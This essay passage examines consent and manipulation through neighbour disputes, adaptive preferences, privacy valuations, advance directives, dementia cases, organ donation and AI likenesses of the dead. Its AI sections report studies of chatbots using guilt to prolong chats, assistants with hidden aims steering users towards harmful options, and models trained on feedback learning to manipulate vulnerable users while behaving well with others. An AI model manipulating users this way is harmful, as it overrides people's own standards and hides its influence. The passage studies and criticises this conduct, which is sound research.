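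Jubb (2017), in *Consent and deception*, objects that the principle can't be confined to sex, and that deception plays an important part in smoothing social relations. Suppose Tom insincerely praises Joan's singing, and she invites him to dinner only because she believes him. On Dougherty's view, Tom has no valid permission to be in her house. Dougherty can answer that some rights matter much more than others, so Tom has committed only a trivial trespass. But that answer doesn't extend to sex, where Dougherty holds that every violation is serious. If Joan had sex with Tom because of the same lie, it would belong in the same broad category as impersonating her husband.

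Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, take a middle position. They think the deceived person gives valid consent, but sometimes to a different act from the one that happens. Shared conventions about meaning help determine what she agreed to, so secretly removing a condom makes the sex non-consensual while a white lie doesn't. This fits most people's judgements better than Dougherty's view does. But conventions set the same standard for everyone, so they give someone with an unusual deal-breaker less protection unless she states it. Özbe (2023), in *Sexual Deception*, defends the deal-breaker view against a revival of the old distinction between factum and inducement, though he too proposes a limit to the view.

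Dougherty's argument is stronger when someone has stated the condition. If Victoria says "only if you've never been a soldier", it is hard to see what entitles Chloe to treat that as a minor detail. The argument is weaker when nobody stated a condition and the liar only wanted to seem more interesting. Dougherty leaves open what the law should do, and lawmakers could reasonably let Victoria sue for damages over lies that would not justify sending Chloe to prison.

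### Persuasion without lies

The trumpeter could also raise his neighbour's threshold by explaining that he has an audition next month. If that is true, few people would object. So a rule against influence needs a way to distinguish persuasion from manipulation.

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, for example, and fear should be in proportion to the danger. You manipulate someone when you try to move a lever away from what you take to be its ideal setting. Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous of a faithful wife, because Iago knows the jealousy has no basis. A friend who makes you afraid of a road they know is dangerous isn't manipulating you.

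The case is harder to classify if the trumpeter says nothing and plays for one minute longer each week. After 35 weeks he has gone from 25 minutes to 60, and his neighbour has got used to it and no longer minds. On Noggle's account, whether this is manipulation depends on what the trumpeter thinks. If he believes a sensible person wouldn't be bothered by an hour of trumpet, he has moved his neighbour towards the ideal. If he thinks the annoyance is justified and wants to wear it down, he has manipulated his neighbour.

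That is a fair way to judge the trumpeter's character, but a poor basis for a rule. The neighbour can't see his motives, and a fanatic who sincerely believes everyone should share his tastes could hardly ever count as manipulative. It is also unclear whether an AI system has any view of the ideal setting of someone's emotions, or what that view would be.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum suggested a more practical test in 2019. They regard manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. The trumpeter's plan would probably fail if he announced it on the first day, whereas telling his neighbour about the audition works without concealment. The test misses some cases, since people can openly use guilt to get their way. But an outsider can much more easily check whether an actor disclosed what it was doing than establish what it believed.

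### When nobody did it

Sometimes a threshold is suspiciously high even though nobody set out to raise it. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster argues that people can stop wanting something because they can't have it, without noticing that this is the reason. He calls the result an adaptive preference, and distinguishes it from a deliberate decision to be content with less.

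Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for decades. Only men moved on to better-paid work there, but she didn't complain, because she saw it as the way things were. If Jayamma sets her own standard, her employer hardly wrongs her. Nussbaum instead measures her life against a list of capabilities that everyone should have, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, whether or not she asks for them.

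The list protects Jayamma, but it also lets other people tell her that her satisfaction is a mistake. Elster's test has a similar problem. It can fault a man who goes blind and comes to prefer radio to painting, because he has adapted to what he can have, even though most people would consider that sensible.

Serene Khader tried to avoid both problems in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, was formed under bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. She warns against concluding that someone with such a preference can't make choices. A woman who eats last so that her husband will support the children may be choosing the best option she has. When a preference looks suspicious, Khader wants aid workers to talk to the woman and improve her options rather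 than overrule her.

The most promising approach for the own-standard rule is to change Jayamma's options and then ask her again what she wants. Correcting her threshold for her would bring back the problem of idealisation, in which whoever does the correcting controls the result. An employer could open the better jobs to women, for example, and if Jayamma still preferred carrying bricks, that answer would deserve much more weight than her first one. But changing her options can take years, and someone may have to decide today whether her employer is treating her acceptably.

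### Bob and the conspiracy videos

The design of AI systems raises the same difficulty in mathematical form. Most methods for training AI systems to serve people assume that each person's preferences are fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, a person's reward function scores everything the system does, and the system's actions can change that function.

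One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Each showing scores −100 under his original preferences and +100 under his new ones. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0, and that the system shows him conspiracy theories twice, first while he holds his original preferences and then while he holds his new ones.

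| Whose preferences count | First showing | Second showing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | −100 | −100 | −200 |
| Bob's final preferences | +100 | +100 | +200 |
| Bob's current preferences at each step | −100 | +100 | 0 |

The system's action counts as bad under the first method, good under the second, and neutral under the third. A third showing would raise the third method's total to +100, so the action would then count as good under that method too.

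Carroll and colleagues argue that real systems use something like the methods that fail here. A recommender system that learns from clicks resembles the third method, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. In chatbot training, people often rate an answer after reading it, which resembles the second method. A flattering or misleading answer can then earn a better rating than an honest one.

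Planning further ahead can make this worse. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simplified case with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them, that a system judged by current preferences will always choose to influence the person if it plans far enough ahead and the person's average score would be higher after the change, however large the initial loss. If converting Bob lost 1,000 points once and then gained 1 point a day, the system would make up the loss after 1,000 days. Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either, because a short-sighted system counts the attention clickbait gains now but not the trust it loses later.

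We also can't tell from the numbers whether the influence was bad. The table would be the same if the example involved piano practice, which a child hates at first and comes to love, instead of conspiracy theories. Most people would side with Bob's initial preferences and with the child's later ones, but they would be relying on views about conspiracy theories and music that the model doesn't include.

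### How easily do people's choices shift?

Experiments suggest that a change of interface or a short conversation can alter what people agree to. The standard evidence on deceptive interfaces is a 2021 study in which Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered almost 2,000 Americans an identity-theft protection plan. Of those shown a neutral screen, 11 per cent accepted, compared with 26 per cent of those shown mildly manipulative wording and buttons, and 42 per cent of those shown an aggressive design that made them click through repeated obstacles to refuse. The aggressive design made people angry, but the mild one largely didn't, so complaints are a poor guide to how much a design has influenced people.

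Companies use such designs on a large scale. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing.

AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, can do something similar in conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes from users of popular companion apps. The chatbots replied to roughly two in five with a manipulative tactic, such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these replies increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, which is some evidence that the chatbot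 was overriding their wishes rather than changing them.

Sahand Sabour and colleagues measured shifts in preferences more directly in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025). They had 233 people rate several options in a financial or emotional dilemma, talk to an AI system, and rate the options again. Some talked to a neutral assistant, and others to one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option.

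| | Neutral assistant | Manipulative assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards harmful options, financial | 35.8% | 62.3% |
| Moved towards harmful options, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% |

Giving the manipulative assistant a list of psychological tactics made no clear difference. The dilemmas were hypothetical and the experiment was small, so the figures are weak evidence of how often people would lose real money. But the comparison with the neutral assistant shows that more than half of the financial shift would probably have happened without the manipulation. An investigator who only compared people before and after they talked to the manipulative assistant would have overestimated its effect.

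A model can learn to manipulate users without its developers intending it. In work presented in 2025, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everybody else, a pattern that an average satisfaction score would hardly reveal.

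Users who are being manipulated may not report it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, used an AI system to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it was distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, which is still many people for a product with millions of users. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. If those ratings express the users' own standards for intrusion, users may be approving of influence that undermines those standards.

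### What can a rule do about it?

One remedy is to ignore any change in the threshold that the actor caused improperly. The trumpeter who lied about dying would then have to keep to 25 minutes. Ignoring every change the actor caused would also stop a surgeon from operating on a patient whom he had honestly persuaded to accept surgery. Whoever applies the rule therefore needs a test of what is proper, such as whether the actor lied or hid what it was doing. They also need to know what the threshold would have been otherwise. Sabour's experiment had a control group to show this, but there is no control group for a single neighbour.

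It is simpler to use the standard that the party held before meeting the actor. A dated record of the neighbour's 25 minutes would be hard to dispute. But Carroll and colleagues show that relying on initial preferences can have bad results. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system, a system that follows his initial preferences will try to keep him one, and to win him back if he starts to have doubts. Following initial preferences can even require the system to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he scores every day of it at −10. In practice, many people also first used a smartphone as children, so they have no adult standard from before contact.

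A third possibility is to forbid the influence itself. Carroll and colleagues consider a strict version, in which the system may act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. This protects Bob completely, because nothing the system could show him would meet that condition. It would also rule out the piano lessons, and often the help of a teacher or a therapist, whom people go to because they want to change.

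Forbidding particular methods is more workable. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. This doesn't restrict teachers, but "significant harm" is the same standard for everyone. It may not cover a companion app that guilts someone into chatting for another ten minutes every night.

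None of these remedies works well alone, but the law of undue influence suggests a way to combine them. When a party raises its threshold after dealing with an actor that benefits from the increase, the old threshold could stay in force until the actor shows that it told the truth and used no hidden pressure. For anything serious, the party could also be required to confirm the change later, or after talking to somebody independent. When the party lowers its threshold, the change could take effect at once, since actors seldom gain by persuading people to refuse them. A rival might gain, as when a shop's assistant warns customers off every other shop. Under these rules, a real audition could still persuade the neighbour, and the surgeon's patient could change her mind after speaking to another doctor. The actor would have to keep the records, which is reasonable for a company with millions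 of users but too much to ask of a trumpeter, who should only have to tell the truth.

People can also get help to resist influence. *Protecting agent boundaries* suggests an AI assistant that filters out potentially hostile information before it reaches the user. The assistant could remove the guilt from a chatbot's goodbye or point out the button for refusing. But it would also control what the user hears about everything else, including the company that made it, so it would have more power over her threshold than most of the actors it keeps out. She would be safer if that company gained nothing from what she agrees to, and if she could see what the assistant had removed.

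## What if the protected party contradicts itself?

A threshold can also be unclear when nobody has manipulated the party. Suppose Joan says in a survey that her privacy matters a great deal to her, then lets a bakery pass her address to advertisers for £5 off her bill. If the bakery had already had the right to pass it on, she wouldn't have paid £5 to stop it. A month later she asks the bakery to delete the address. Her actions conflict with her words, the price she puts on her privacy depends on whether she is offered money or asked for it, and she changes her mind over time. The own-standard rule needs one threshold for each act, but Joan's answers and choices imply several.

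### The privacy paradox

The privacy paradox is the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. In a German experiment, shoppers could buy a DVD for one euro less from a shop that asked for their monthly income and full date of birth. About 95 per cent had said they were interested in protecting their personal information, but nearly all chose the cheaper shop. In another study, Gmail users rated the automated scanning of their email at 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness. Only about 35 per cent would pay for a service without it, and half of those would pay no more than $15 a year.

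Some commentators conclude that people don't value privacy much and that legislators should not regulate it. Others reply that confusing design, inertia and manipulation distort what people do. Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, finds the reply convincing but thinks there was never a paradox to explain. The DVD buyers decided that one shop, under strict European data law, was unlikely to harm them with a few facts. Their decision is weak evidence of how much they value privacy in general, just as crossing a busy road is weak evidence of how much a pedestrian values her life. Someone who sells her address to a retailer for a dollar would not sell it to a stalker. People can also value having the choice, for themselves and for others, even when they choose to disclose.

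If Solove is right, much of the contradiction disappears. A survey answer about privacy in general doesn't set a threshold for any particular act, and thresholds vary with the actor and the purpose. Refusing to pay isn't a waiver either, since the neighbour may hate the trumpet and still think he shouldn't have to pay for quiet.

The argument is weaker when people's words were specific. Alessandro Acquisti and Jens Grossklags found that, among the people they studied who were highly concerned about the collection of identifying details such as their names and addresses, 87.5 per cent had signed up for a loyalty card using their real details. They handed over the same kind of data they said they were concerned about, though perhaps they trusted the shop. The safest reading is that they gave one shop permission for one purpose, and that their stated concern still applies to everybody else.

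People may also know their threshold, t, but not the size of the act's effect, m. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, offered 610 people an AI shopping assistant that raised their earnings but might lead to higher prices later. Some risked a leak of their data to a pricing algorithm, and others risked a random surcharge that cost the same. When people knew that the chance was 30 per cent, about half of each group used the assistant. When they knew only that the chance was between 10 and 50 per cent, those facing a leak were less willing to use the assistant than those facing a surcharge. An observer who inferred people's thresholds from their behaviour would therefore have got different answers depending on how precisely the risk was described.

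### Ten dollars or twelve

*What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) reports the best-known test of how the way a privacy choice is offered affects what people choose. At a shopping mall near Pittsburgh, researchers rewarded 349 women for filling in a survey with one of two gift cards. One was worth $10 and anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers would link the shopper's name to what she bought with it. Some women received one card and were then told they could swap it for the other, which was within arm's reach. Others read a description of both cards and chose one.

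| How the researchers put the choice | Ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Gave her the $10 card and offered a swap | 52.1% |
| Let her choose, describing the $10 card first | 42.2% |
| Let her choose, describing the $12 card first | 26.7% |
| Gave her the $12 card and offered a swap | 9.7% |

Another group chose between a tracked $10 card and an anonymous $12 card, and 95.7 per cent took the anonymous one, so the women evidently understood the offer. The effect of the order in which the cards were described could be due to chance, but the effect of which card the women started with is far too large for that.

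Because the researchers assigned women to groups at random, the percentages allow a rough estimate of how many had a settled preference. If nobody would swap away from both cards, about 10 women in 100 would end up with the anonymous card whichever they started with, and 48 would end up with the extra $2. The other 42 would keep whatever they were given, so their choices don't show what they will tolerate. A company that handed out only tracked cards would see 90 per cent of its customers accept tracking, and could claim to be following the customers' own standards.

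Nobody seems to have published an exact repeat of the experiment, but several later studies also found that the prices people put on privacy were unstable. Winegar and Sunstein surveyed 2,416 Americans for *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (2019) and found that the median person would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would demand $80 to give access to it. For *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (2023), Lin and Strulov-Shlain asked 5,028 Facebook users what they would charge for their data. Showing them a list of prices from $0 to $50, rather than from $50 to $100, lowered their valuations by 37 to 53 per cent. But the lower list also raised the share of people who named extremely high prices or refused to sell at all, from 15.5 to 21.2 per cent.

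People don't reveal a clear price for their personal data when they get real offers, either. In *Personal-Data Disclosure in a Field Experiment* (Plesch and Wolff, 2018), a German bakery delivery service offered 174 customers between €0.25 and €28.41 for permission to pass on their contact details. About 30 per cent agreed, and the size of the offer was a surprisingly weak predictor of who did.

People may rank their personal details more consistently than they price them. Tan, Sharif and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Realistic Privacy Valuations*, had 434 people price seven personal details for six kinds of buyer. People who had already given some details asked less for their phone number ($9.20 instead of $13.82) and home address ($8.01 instead of $10.60), but not for the other five. The average ranking, with gender least valuable and phone number most, was the same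 in every version of the experiment. An AI assistant could therefore learn that Mira guards her phone number more closely than her age, even without a reliable price for either.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the gift-card experiment as the cleanest demonstration that consent law wrongly assumes people make stable, informed and rational decisions. A choice over $2 is weak support for so broad a claim, and more than half the women probably did have a stable preference. The experiment is better evidence against treating a single click as someone's threshold. For a decision that matters, the actor could ask both what the person would pay for protection and what she would take to give it up. If the two answers point to different decisions, she has no settled standard on that point, and a default that the actor didn't choose should apply.

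### Taking consent back

When people change their minds, the law usually follows the later decision. In *Ciarlariello v. Schacter* (1993), a patient told doctors to stop during a diagnostic procedure on the blood vessels of her brain. The Supreme Court of Canada held that doctors must stop when a patient withdraws consent, unless stopping would endanger the patient. She lost her case because, once she had calmed down, she told them to go ahead.

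Withdrawing consent changes what an actor may do next, but it doesn't change the status of past actions. Under the GDPR, a company that relied on Joan's consent to use her address must stop when she withdraws that consent, but its earlier use stays lawful. Deleting the address may not help much if forty advertisers already have copies.

People are also less free to revoke permission once others have relied on it. In 1915 an English court held that a cinema could not withdraw its permission for a ticket-holder to stay until the end of the film, provided he behaved himself. The rule is different where someone's body or reproduction is at stake. In 2001 Natallie Evans and her partner created embryos before surgeons removed her ovaries. They separated, and he withdrew his consent to her using the embryos. British law let either of them withdraw consent until a clinic placed an embryo in her womb;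 after that, enforcing his change of mind would have meant interfering with her body. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the law in 2007, although the embryos were her only chance of having a genetically related child.

The right to revoke is most useful to people who expect to learn something. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, argues that uncertainty explains most puzzling privacy choices, and that uncertain people will give something up to keep their options open. People who fear temptation will instead give something up to limit their options, as a gambler does when he leaves his credit card at home. Cofone offered 357 Americans a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 one if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink. They could choose at once or wait a week for more details.

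When waiting cost $1, 17 of 118 people waited. When choosing at once cost $1, 12 of 120 paid it to lock in their privacy. That difference is too small to show much. Cofone puts more weight on the finding that 61 per cent waited when choosing early cost a dollar, compared with 22 per cent when both options were free. But anyone who didn't care when they chose would also have waited, to save the dollar. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many people want flexibility, and at least a few seem to have wanted to commit early instead.

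### Tied to the mast

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. A Ulysses arrangement lets people bind themselves in a similar way when they expect to want the wrong thing later. In psychiatry, this is called a self-binding directive. A woman with bipolar disorder might write, while she is well, that doctors should take her to hospital when she next becomes manic, even if she objects. If she could revoke the directive at any time, it would be useless, because she would revoke it when she became manic.

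The law varies on whether people can bind themselves in advance to mental health treatment. In Washington State, people can make a mental health directive that they can't revoke while they lack capacity, and it can authorise up to 14 days in hospital over their objection. Dutch law also recognises self-binding declarations, but a judge must still authorise the treatment. English law lets people refuse treatment in advance but doesn't let them bind themselves to accept it. Doctors who detain a patient under mental health law can usually override an advance refusal.

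In 2021, Tania Gergel and colleagues analysed written answers from 565 people in the UK who said they had bipolar disorder, and found that 82 per cent endorsed self-binding directives. Most of those explained that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. About 12 per cent rejected the directives, some because they regarded their thinking during an episode as valid. Respondents chose to take part, so the exact percentages may not hold for patients in general.

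There is less evidence on whether such directives work. In 2016, Mark de Jong and colleagues pooled randomised trials of advance statements and found that the statements reduced compulsory admissions by 23 per cent. But the trials mainly tested plans that recorded patients' preferences, not directives that overrode their later objections. The benefit may have come from patients talking to staff about the next crisis.

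The directive could be abused because someone other than the patient decides when it takes effect. A doctor who finds her difficult could call her excitement mania and then use the directive she signed to override her objections. The directive should therefore name signs that an outsider can check, such as three nights without sleep, and someone independent of the treating doctor should confirm them. Once she has recovered, she can say whether she is glad they held her to it, and revoke it if she isn't.

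### Margo's peanut butter sandwiches

Someone with advanced dementia won't recover to give that answer. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described visiting Margo, a 54-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. She enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, painted the same picture again and again, and read mysteries, though her place in the book changed from day to day. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had known.

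In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo, a woman with dementia, had signed a directive years earlier refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she got after the dementia began. If she now had pneumonia that antibiotics would easily cure, Dworkin thought the doctors should let her die. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes one's life as a whole good. Because Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, he thought her earlier view still stands. He argued that autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives according to their own values, and that Margo used that ability when she signed.

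The law professor Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that many people take life as it comes and don't care about its overall shape. Those who sign directives often know little about what dementia is like, and if they later turn out to be content with it, they can no longer revise the document. Dresser also raised the possibility that, after such a profound change, Margo is too loosely connected to the woman who signed the directive to be bound by it. She would have doctors treat Margo for the sake of her present life.

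Dworkin's view is hard to accept in a variation of the case. Suppose Margo had also directed her carers to take away her paints because she thought painting the same picture every day was undignified. Dworkin's reasoning about critical interests would still apply, but taking the paints from a woman who loves them seems cruel. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's disease still value things, rather than merely enjoying them, long after they have lost their grasp of their lives as a whole. If so, Margo's painting may express a standard of her own.

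One difficulty for Dresser's view is the case of an observant Jewish man who has forgotten his religion and would happily eat the care home's bacon. Most people would think the staff wrong him by serving it, even though he would enjoy it and never know. Her worry about identity also implies too much, because if Margo is no longer the person who signed the directive, it is unclear why she should still own that person's house.

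The two variations differ in how much the person living now would lose if the earlier standard were followed. The man would lose almost nothing, because he would like a kosher breakfast just as much. Margo would lose her paints, and in Dworkin's original case her life. The earlier standard should therefore prevail when the present person would lose little, and give way when they would lose something they still plainly enjoy. A serious drawback is that a woman who dreads ending up like Margo can't be sure anyone will follow her instructions, and she may feel driven to end her life early, while she still can.

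Courts have differed on how much weight to give the earlier self. In England, an advance refusal lapses if the person has done anything clearly inconsistent with it, and a judge held in 2021 that this can include things done after losing capacity. That helps someone who asks for treatment, but it is less clear whether enjoying simple pleasures, such as sandwiches, is enough. The Dutch Supreme Court gave more weight to the earlier self in 2020, when it held that doctors may rely on an earlier written request to carry out euthanasia on a patient with advanced dementia. The patient in that case, unlike Margo, had often been distressed. A doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and relatives held her down when she moved during the procedure.

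### Choosing among conflicting standards

When a party's standards conflict, an actor could follow the latest one, the one the party considered most carefully, or the most protective one, meaning the lowest threshold the party has ever set. Each of these simple rules goes wrong in the case of Ruth, an imaginary woman with bipolar disorder.

- In January, while well, Ruth writes a directive with her psychiatrist. If she stops sleeping and starts giving her money away, doctors should keep her in hospital for up to two weeks and give her a particular sedative, whatever she says then.
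- In May, still well, she takes the sedative for the first time and has a frightening reaction. She tells her sister on the telephone that she will never take it again, but doesn't get round to changing the directive.
- In September she is manic, hasn't slept for three nights and is giving away her savings. She refuses both the hospital and the sedative.

| Rule | Hospital? | Sedative? |
|---|---|---|
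| Latest standard (September) | No | No |
| Most considered standard (January) | Yes | Yes |
| Most protective standard | No | No |

When Ruth was last able to think about it, she wanted the hospital without the sedative, and none of the rules produces that. Following her latest standard cancels the directive in the situation she wrote it for. Following her most considered standard ignores what she learned in May, because she said it in a telephone call instead of a signed document. Following her most protective standard lets any refusal, however old, override every later permission, so if Ruth had turned down a hospital bed at twenty, she could never accept one. "Protective" could instead mean whatever keeps her safest, but then the doctors' view of her safety would replace her own standard.

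A better rule takes each act separately and follows the latest decision she made while able to weigh it. Her January decision then applies to the hospital, and her May decision to the sedative. Someone must still judge when she was able to decide and whether her sister's account is reliable. The rule also resolves only conflicts between earlier and later decisions. A shop can't use it to work out which gift card a woman really prefers, because she was equally capable whichever card she started with.

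The same rule would require following Margo's directive and letting her die. The case for an exception is that Ruth can change her directive in October if she regrets what it did to her, while Margo will never be able to change hers.

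## What if the protected party cannot be asked at all?

Margo can't revise her directive, but she can still show her carers that she loves her paints, whereas people who are dead or not yet born can't show any preference. An actor also can't ask relatives he can't identify, or people who flee whenever outsiders come near. He may be tempted to work out what the absent party would have said.

### What the party would have agreed to

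The political philosopher John Rawls argued that principles of justice are fair if people would choose them without knowing their own talents and tastes. Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose two poker players discover mid-hand that a card is missing. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. He would surely have agreed beforehand to abandon such hands, but Dworkin thinks this adds nothing to the case for abandoning this one, because the rule's fairness doesn't depend on what he would have said. Likewise, someone who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning that it was valuable, needn't accept $100 on Wednesday.

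Dworkin allowed an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If the man would have agreed to a transfusion at that moment, he loses nothing by not being asked.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, distinguishes two objections to relying on hypothetical consent. The first is that consent is a power that has no effect until someone uses it, just as water that would have been in the glass doesn't quench your thirst. The second is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. If a transfusion is permissible because the patient would agree, and she would agree because she wants to live, then her wish to live already justifies it.

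Enoch answers the second objection by pointing out that she might have agreed for many reasons, such as fear of death, obedience to doctors or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible in all these cases, the best explanation is that she would have agreed, since that is what the cases have in common.

For Enoch, whether hypothetical consent can stand in for actual consent depends on why consent matters. He compares a Christian Scientist, whose faith forbids transfusions, with a man who is terrified of needles but wishes he weren't. Both would refuse treatment if they were awake. Once they are unconscious, there is no serious problem with treating the frightened man, but treating the Christian Scientist still goes against her deepest commitments. Enoch calls the concern with respecting such commitments nonalienation. He calls the concern with having the final say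 sovereignty. If he asks his daughter for the salt and she withholds it for the sake of his health, she doesn't violate his deepest commitments, but she overrules him on something that was his to decide. Hypothetical consent can satisfy the concern for nonalienation but not the concern for sovereignty.

The own-standard rule is mainly about sovereignty, since the party itself sets the threshold. Even a correct guess at an absent party's threshold doesn't respect its sovereignty. An actor can still avoid going against the party's commitments if the party has some and left evidence of them. But those commitments may conflict with what the party would have consented to. Enoch imagines an unconscious patient, a devout Christian Scientist, who if awake would have lost his nerve and asked for a blood transfusion. Enoch isn't sure whether the patient's commitments against the transfusion or his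 hypothetical consent to it should prevail.

### Organ donation without a decision

The dead often leave plenty of evidence of what they would have counted as intrusion, but philosophers have long disputed whether anything can intrude on them. Epicurus thought death couldn't harm us because we no longer exist when it comes, while the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that some interests, such as reputation, survive the person who had them. The law is mostly consistent with Feinberg's view, at least in its treatment of bodies.

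In England, the *Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019* treats adults who die without deciding whether to donate their organs as having agreed to do so. This does not apply if a close relative or friend provides information that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that the dead person would not have agreed. The act also excludes people who had lived in England for less than a year and people who had long lacked the capacity to understand the rule.

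A person gives actual consent by doing something, such as joining a register or telling a sister. Under deemed consent, the law treats silence as permission by default, and the person may never have heard of the rule. Under the GDPR, a company couldn't rely on silence as consent to send advertisements.

In practice the family has more power than the Act suggests. The Human Tissue Authority's *Code F* (2023) says that relatives can't revoke valid consent but will strongly influence whether donation goes ahead, because consent permits donation without requiring it. It adds that donation should not proceed if the only basis is deemed consent and there is no family to talk to. The regulator thinks the risk to public trust would outweigh the gain in organs.

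According to NHS Blood and Transplant (2026), which runs the donor register, 167 British families overruled a relative's expressed decision to donate in 2025/26. Where only deemed consent applied, families refused in 602 of 1,092 cases, or 55 per cent. Overall, the share of families supporting donation fell from 69 per cent in 2020/21 to 57 per cent.

Under the Act, relatives are asked for information about the dead person, but some refuse donation because they can't face the wait or the thought of surgery. The 55 per cent therefore doesn't measure what the dead wanted. LSHTM, a London university specialising in public health, reports that many people see presumed consent as a weaker commitment than opting in. They are right, because not objecting is weaker evidence of what someone wanted than signing up.

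The 167 refusals are harder to defend. A family's distress can block a donation the dead person had registered for, although a registered "no" stands unless the family knows of a later "yes". Protecting refusals more strongly than permissions makes sense when a mistake would injure a living patient, but a dead donor whose family overrules him also loses what he chose. Relatives of a registered donor should have to offer some reason to think he changed his mind. The best argument against this requirement is that operating over a family's protests might frighten many other people off the register.

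### Who can object to an AI copy of the dead?

*Forgiveness Before Permission* describes how, in autumn 2025, OpenAI's video app Sora let users depict dead celebrities, but not living ones, without permission. According to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*, one video showed King making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. Fortune (2025) reported that after his daughter Bernice complained, OpenAI paused depictions of him and said that other estates could ask for the same. Depictions of the dead were therefore allowed by default until an estate noticed and objected.

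In December 2025 New York adopted the opposite default for some of the dead. Debevoise's *New York Enacts Landmark AI & Right of Publicity Laws* (2025) explains that anyone using a dead person's name, voice or likeness commercially now needs prior consent from the heirs or executors. The law covers only people whose likeness had commercial value when they died or because they died, so it does little for someone like a schoolteacher. Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026) lists exceptions, including documentaries, biographical works, news and political campaigns.

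China's draft rules of April 2026 would require explicit consent before anyone turns a person's likeness or voice into a "digital human", according to China Daily. The dead can't give consent, though Chinese law already lets their spouses, children and parents sue over misuse of their likeness. In Britain, the MP Chi Onwurah proposed a bill in September 2026 to ban digital copies of people without their explicit consent. Her outline, *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, suggests exempting copies of the dead.

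These rules mostly depend on what the heirs want. A few people have set their own standard, such as the actor Robin Williams, who restricted the use of his image for 25 years after his death. Heirs can have a good idea of what someone would have wanted, but they may also profit from a licence or want to make the copy themselves.

A driver shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in Arizona in 2021. At the sentencing in 2025, his sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of Pelkey, made by his family, addressed the court. The judge said he "loved that AI", CBS News reported, and imposed ten and a half years, more than the prosecution had requested. In September 2026 an appeals court overturned the sentence, holding that the judge had made a fundamental error by allowing and relying on the video (O'Grady, 2026, *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living*).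 The state and the family had argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from other videos shown at sentencings, according to Mealey's.

Wales left out anything she wasn't sure her brother would have said. The likeness didn't forgive the gunman or ask for a particular sentence. That was a careful use of hypothetical consent, but it covered only the script. The people who wanted the video also answered the separate question of whether Pelkey would have wanted to appear at all.

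### Peoples who keep away

In 2025, the campaign group Survival International counted at least 196 indigenous groups living in isolation, nearly all of them in the Amazon. Some make it plain that they want to be left alone. After the 2004 tsunami, a man on North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean aimed his bow at a helicopter looking for survivors. Others slip away when loggers approach, or leave crossed spears on a path.

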